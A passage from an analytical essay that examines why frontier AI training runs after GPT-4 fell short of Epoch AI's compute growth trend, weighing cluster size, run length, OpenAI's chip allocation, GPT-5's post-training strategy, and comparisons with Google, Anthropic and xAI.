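xAI shows that a developer could get close to the limit. Its Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 23 times GPT-4's compute. That is more than 100,000 H100s could do in 100 days in BF16 and about 80% of what they could do in FP8. Grok 4 was still 1.7 times below the trend, and nearly all of that shortfall came from hardware.

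The figures for 2026 are the weakest. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that there is little data on closed models after early 2025. The cluster limit could be too low, because other sites were growing quickly in early 2026, or too high, because Microsoft may not have offered the whole Atlanta site to one developer. OpenAI's 100,000 GB200 chips could do 40 to 70 times GPT-4's compute in 100 days, so if the estimate of 60 times is right, OpenAI ran close to the limit of the cluster it actually used.

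### Run length

The assumption of 100 days of training attributes to hardware some of the gap that came from developers' choices. The training times of the largest models grew by a factor of 1.4 a year until GPT-4 and then stayed near three months. Had they kept growing, a run for a mid-2025 release would have lasted about 2.2 times as long, and 100,000 H100s could have done 35 times GPT-4's compute in BF16, only slightly below the trend. In FP8 the same run would have passed the trend. Developers who kept runs short to release models sooner therefore made the hardware limit tighter than it had to be.

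The limit would have tightened later anyway. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is about 3.3-fold growth a year, compared with a fivefold trend in training compute. A developer that trains at one site for a fixed time therefore falls behind the trend by a factor of 1.5 every year, even if it uses the whole site. To keep up, it has to train for longer, link several sites or get more out of each chip.

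### Where the trend line starts

GPT-4 may have been unusually large for its time, though the reasoning so far treats it as a typical point on the trend. Epoch AI fits its trend to the five largest models at each date, so the line can pass well below the single largest. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic trained its Mythos model with around 10²⁷ FLOP, and says this is roughly what Epoch AI's longer trend would predict. A line growing fivefold a year that reaches 10²⁷ FLOP in spring 2026 passes through about 7 × 10²⁴ in March 2023, a third of GPT-4's compute.

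On that lower line, the trend reaches only 2.7 times GPT-4's compute in mid-2024 and about 13 times in mid-2025. The largest clusters could do more than that in both years, even in BF16. Hardware would then explain none of the gap until 2026, and the gap would be much smaller, at a factor of 1.5 in mid-2024, about 4.5 in mid-2025 and 1.6 in September 2026.

Extrapolating from GPT-3 leads to the opposite conclusion. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and came out in May 2020. Fivefold growth per year for the 2.8 years until GPT-4 gives 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4 used. But GPT-3 was exceptional too, so a line through OpenAI's two biggest successes probably overstates the trend for the industry as a whole.

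The estimate also depends on GPT-4's release date. Greg Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 had finished training around August 2022. OpenAI released it about seven months later, while the accounting allows only about three months between the end of the large run and release for later models. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 as quickly, the trend would have started four months earlier and been 1.7 times as high at every later date. This would raise the hardware part by the same factor, to about 3 in BF16 and 1.7 in FP8 in mid-2024.

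Assuming growth of four times a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, instead lowers the hardware part in BF16 to 1.3 in mid-2024, 1.5 in mid-2025 and 1.8 in September 2026, and almost eliminates it in FP8. The estimate for any one year therefore depends more on the assumptions than on the hardware. Under every assumption, developers' choices mattered in mid-2024 and mid-2025.

### Whether anyone could have trained a much larger model in 2024

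In June 2024 Patel and Nishball blamed the stall at GPT-4's level on developers' inability to put far more compute into one model. The hardware figures support this if "far more" means at least ten times GPT-4's compute. A run that size needed about 63,000 H100s for 100 days in BF16, or about 36,000 in FP8, and the largest cluster in early 2024 had about 29,000.

Existing chips could have supported a smaller increase, to four to eight times GPT-4's compute, but the leading models of that summer used less than twice GPT-4's compute. Patel and Nishball's own examples suggest that more compute alone wasn't enough. They say Google's Gemini Ultra, Nvidia's Nemotron 340B and Meta's Llama 3 405B used similar or greater compute than GPT-4 but failed to surpass it because their architecture was inferior.

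GPT-4o could change this conclusion. Epoch AI elsewhere estimates that its training took 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But if the higher estimate of about 2 × 10²⁶ is right, OpenAI used its best cluster almost fully, and the apparent stagnation came from using the compute to train a small model on a lot of data.

### How much of its computing OpenAI could spare

A developer that had enough chips for a larger model might still have had good reasons to use them for other work. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it rented had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into the equivalent of about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100s. The table compares these totals with the number of chips needed to stay on the trend for 100 days.

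| Release date | H100s for a run on trend, FP8 to BF16 | OpenAI's total at the previous year-end | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 29,000 to 51,000 | 100,000 | 29% to 51% |
| Mid-2025 | 144,000 to 252,000 | 400,000 | 36% to 63% |
| September 2026 | 1.0 to 1.8 million | 1.7 million | 59% to 104% |

Staying on the training compute trend would have taken around a third of OpenAI's total computing power in early 2024 and most of it by 2026, because the trend grew fivefold a year while OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold. The totals also include older chips that don't support FP8 and chips spread over many sites.

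Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, made a similar argument in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000. According to the article, the run would probably have taken about half of the fleet for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible" because OpenAI needed the chips to serve customers and run experiments. The article cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute went to serving.

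In 2024, most of OpenAI's compute spending went to experiments. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on running models for users that year, according to Epoch AI, and roughly $5 billion on research and training. The final training runs of the models it released took only a small part of the $5 billion.

Given these numbers, "choice" is too strong a word for part of the gap. OpenAI chose experiments over a bigger run, but the number of chips it could pay for and house limited its total computing power. A faster chip generation would have eased this shortage only by making computing cheaper.

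The experiments were also preparation for later runs. Transformer reported that Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, has argued that developers should get their methods right before committing to an expensive run. With software improving threefold a year, spending on experiments can improve the next model more than a somewhat larger final run would.

### Epoch AI's account of GPT-5

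GPT-5 is the clearest case of a developer training a model with less compute than it had used for an earlier one. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released six months before.

Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning, which became effective around September 2024, let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model like GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a model that costs $20 million to pretrain performs equally well after the same $2 million of post-training, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure rough because it comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

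Cheaper performance doesn't by itself explain why OpenAI chose a smaller run. It could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or spent a GPT-4.5-sized budget on post-training a small model. Either would probably have produced a better model than the smaller run did.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model because it lacked the time and experimental compute to scale post-training on a larger one. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of testing, and each test takes longer on a large model because the model has to work through the tasks. It also needs good tasks, which people have to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and some people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. OpenAI therefore scaled post-training as far as it could on the smaller model and released the result. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5, including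 experiments, probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5.

This account fits the size of the gap in mid-2025, when developers trained with 5 to 9 times less compute than the largest cluster allowed. It doesn't explain the gap in mid-2024, because the reasoning methods came later. For that period, *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* makes an earlier version of the same argument, estimating that GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 and did as well or better. The gains came from better data late in training, synthetic examples of following instructions, and feedback from people and other models. Still, a smaller model could have used as much training compute as GPT-4 or more.

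Epoch AI's explanation is weakest in its evidence about motives. OpenAI hasn't publicly explained the decision in these terms, so the explanation depends on Epoch AI's reading of what a company under competitive pressure would do. Hardware timing also matters indirectly, because with more experimental compute in early 2025, OpenAI could have post-trained a larger model in the same time, and Blackwell racks would have supplied some of that compute.

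### Large models that disappointed

A developer has less reason to train a bigger model if its last big one did badly. You told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and that this was "a big disaster" from the company's point of view. Grok 4 used more pretraining data than any earlier model, according to Transformer, but observers didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

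*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* tested whether extra pretraining had stopped improving models. Over eight months in 2024, Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Methods changed little in that time, so differences between the models mostly reflect scale. The paper fitted the models' benchmark scores against pretraining compute and extended the line to GPT-4.5, assuming GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 scored on the line or above it.

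That result suggests that GPT-4.5 disappointed because people compared it with smaller models that had better post-training, and because two years of intermediate releases had hidden the progress since GPT-4. The test is crude because it extends the line well beyond the largest Llama model, and because OpenAI's post-training in 2025 was better than Meta's in 2024, which would raise GPT-4.5's scores for reasons unrelated to scale.

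Compute estimates cover only models that developers announced, so a large run that failed and never led to a release would look the same as a decision not to train. Some of the gap attributed to developers' choices may therefore come from failed runs, but there is no good way to estimate how much. SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI had pretraining problems before GPT-5.5, which would fit this explanation, but OpenAI hasn't described any abandoned run.

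### Data and the cost of serving

The OpenAI team behind GPT-4.5 has pointed to data as a limit. Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, quotes the team as saying "we're no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce" and concludes that high-quality data had become the main bottleneck.

This seems at odds with Amin Tootoonchian's remark that OpenAI couldn't get enough compute for GPT-4.5 in one cluster. Both can be true, because OpenAI trained the model at several sites, and its total computing power grew fourfold in 2024.

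A rough calculation suggests that data alone didn't hold back runs before 2026. At 120 training tokens per active parameter, a sparse model on the trend for mid-2025 would need about 130 trillion tokens, and one rough guess puts the supply of useful, unique data at around 200 trillion. A model on the trend for September 2026 would need almost 350 trillion, so its developer would have had to repeat data or train a model larger than ideal. Data quality could become a limit earlier, especially for reasoning, where useful signal is scarce. Developers also don't reveal how much data they have.

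The cost of serving large models on H100s gave developers another reason to keep their models small in 2024. Epoch AI doubts that this cost mattered much for GPT-5, since OpenAI could have trained a larger model and distilled it into a cheaper one.

### Google and Anthropic

Google and Anthropic are useful for testing the hardware explanation because they could train on chips that didn't depend on Nvidia's schedule. Anthropic rents Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Nvidia chips. If Nvidia's delays had caused the gap, Google and Anthropic should have scaled up sooner than OpenAI, Meta and xAI.

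| Developer | Model | Released | Compute, relative to GPT-4 | Trend at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 1.8 | 9 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | February 2025 | 21 | 22 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 12 to 21 | 23 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 7 | 34 |

Google did move first, releasing Gemini 1.0 Ultra nine months after GPT-4. The model used more than twice as much compute as GPT-4 and was only a factor of 1.4 below the trend. No one with Nvidia chips had released a model of that size by then. But Google doesn't seem to have kept up that pace. Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini 1.5 Pro is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below GPT-4, though it comes from benchmark scores and could easily be off by a factor of two.

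Epoch AI gives no compute figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro or 2.5 Pro and says only that they probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* lists Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-4.5 among the largest models that developers trained across several clusters. This suggests a large run, so Google may have been close to the trend in 2025 without outsiders knowing.

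Google's researchers can't necessarily use most of the chips the company owns. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned around five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world's total, but about half of its compute went to Google Cloud. Some of the rest runs advertising and recommendation systems. Epoch AI isn't sure whether Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, had more compute than OpenAI.

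Anthropic scaled up later than OpenAI and xAI, despite its access to other chips. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, took about as much compute to train as GPT-4. Anthropic told Interconnects that it wouldn't count Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, as a 10²⁶ FLOP run, but that future models would be much bigger. The compute estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, ranging from 2 to 9 times GPT-4's, and even the top of that range is far below the trend.

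Money explains Anthropic's early position better than chip supply does. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A training run that kept to the trend in mid-2024 would have cost $140 million to $245 million at $2 per H100-hour, or about a third to more than half of that year's spending. In 2024, Anthropic's cloud bill was a little over 40% of OpenAI's. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter.

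By the end of 2025, Amazon's campus in Indiana had Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, most or all of them for Anthropic. In FP8, a third of that capacity would be enough for a 10²⁷ FLOP run in 100 days. Greenblatt's estimate for Mythos is that size, but he derived it from Anthropic's overall supply, so it isn't independent evidence that Anthropic used the chips this way. He also grouped Mythos with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then called Spud, in a generation of models that improved largely through larger or better pretraining. If he is right, developers with and without Nvidia's chips made this advance at about the same time.

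xAI relied on Nvidia entirely and still passed 10²⁶ FLOP before any other developer in Epoch AI's records, by putting nearly all its effort into one cluster and one model. The comparison therefore gives the hardware explanation only modest support: Google's early lead fits it, but Anthropic's delay and xAI's speed point to money and priorities. It is a comparison of five companies with uncertain figures, so it can't rule out that Nvidia's schedule cost OpenAI or Meta several months.

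### Epoch AI's forecast for GPT-6

In its September 2025 account of GPT-5, Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI's next flagship, "GPT-6", would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. Post-training had been a tiny part of the compute budget, so developers could multiply it without adding much to the total, but Epoch AI argued that this couldn't last much more than a year. Once post-training used as much compute as pretraining, tripling it again would require a large increase in the whole budget. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had said in early 2025 that they could keep scaling reinforcement learning at that rate for only one or two years.

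*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* predicted that pretraining would return for a different reason. Reinforcement learning in every field that customers care about is expensive, and gains in one field can damage abilities in another. Models that reason at length are also costly to run. A better base model improves many abilities at once and may need fewer tokens to reach an answer.

Axios reported that GPT-6 Astra came from OpenAI's largest run so far, so the forecast was right about total compute. Epoch AI had also expected the Abilene site to make a larger run possible, and OpenAI trained Astra there on Blackwell chips.

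It is less certain whether OpenAI scaled up pretraining again, because it hasn't said how much of Astra's compute went to pretraining. OpenAI pretrained GPT-5.5 from scratch a few months before Astra, which is better evidence that the company went back to training new base models in 2026.

You, who was more cautious than his colleagues, expected no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. Astra's 100,000 chips could do about that much in 100 days, but that total would include reinforcement learning. If Greenblatt's guess about Mythos is right, You's date was about a year too late.

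Epoch AI also thought that training compute might return to its old growth rate, but OpenAI's largest runs don't show this yet. From GPT-4.5 to Astra, the compute of a typical run on the available chips rose from 12 to 40 times GPT-4's in BF16, or from 21 to 70 times in FP8. Both are 3.3-fold increases over 18 months, or about 2.2-fold a year. The rate would be higher if Astra's run lasted longer than 100 days, but the run would have to last almost a year to match fivefold annual growth.

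The next step could be larger. Jensen Huang has said that 400,000 GPUs are planned. If they are GB200s, they could do 160 times GPT-4's compute in 100 days in BF16, or 280 times in FP8. The trend from GPT-4 had already reached 280 times when Astra came out.
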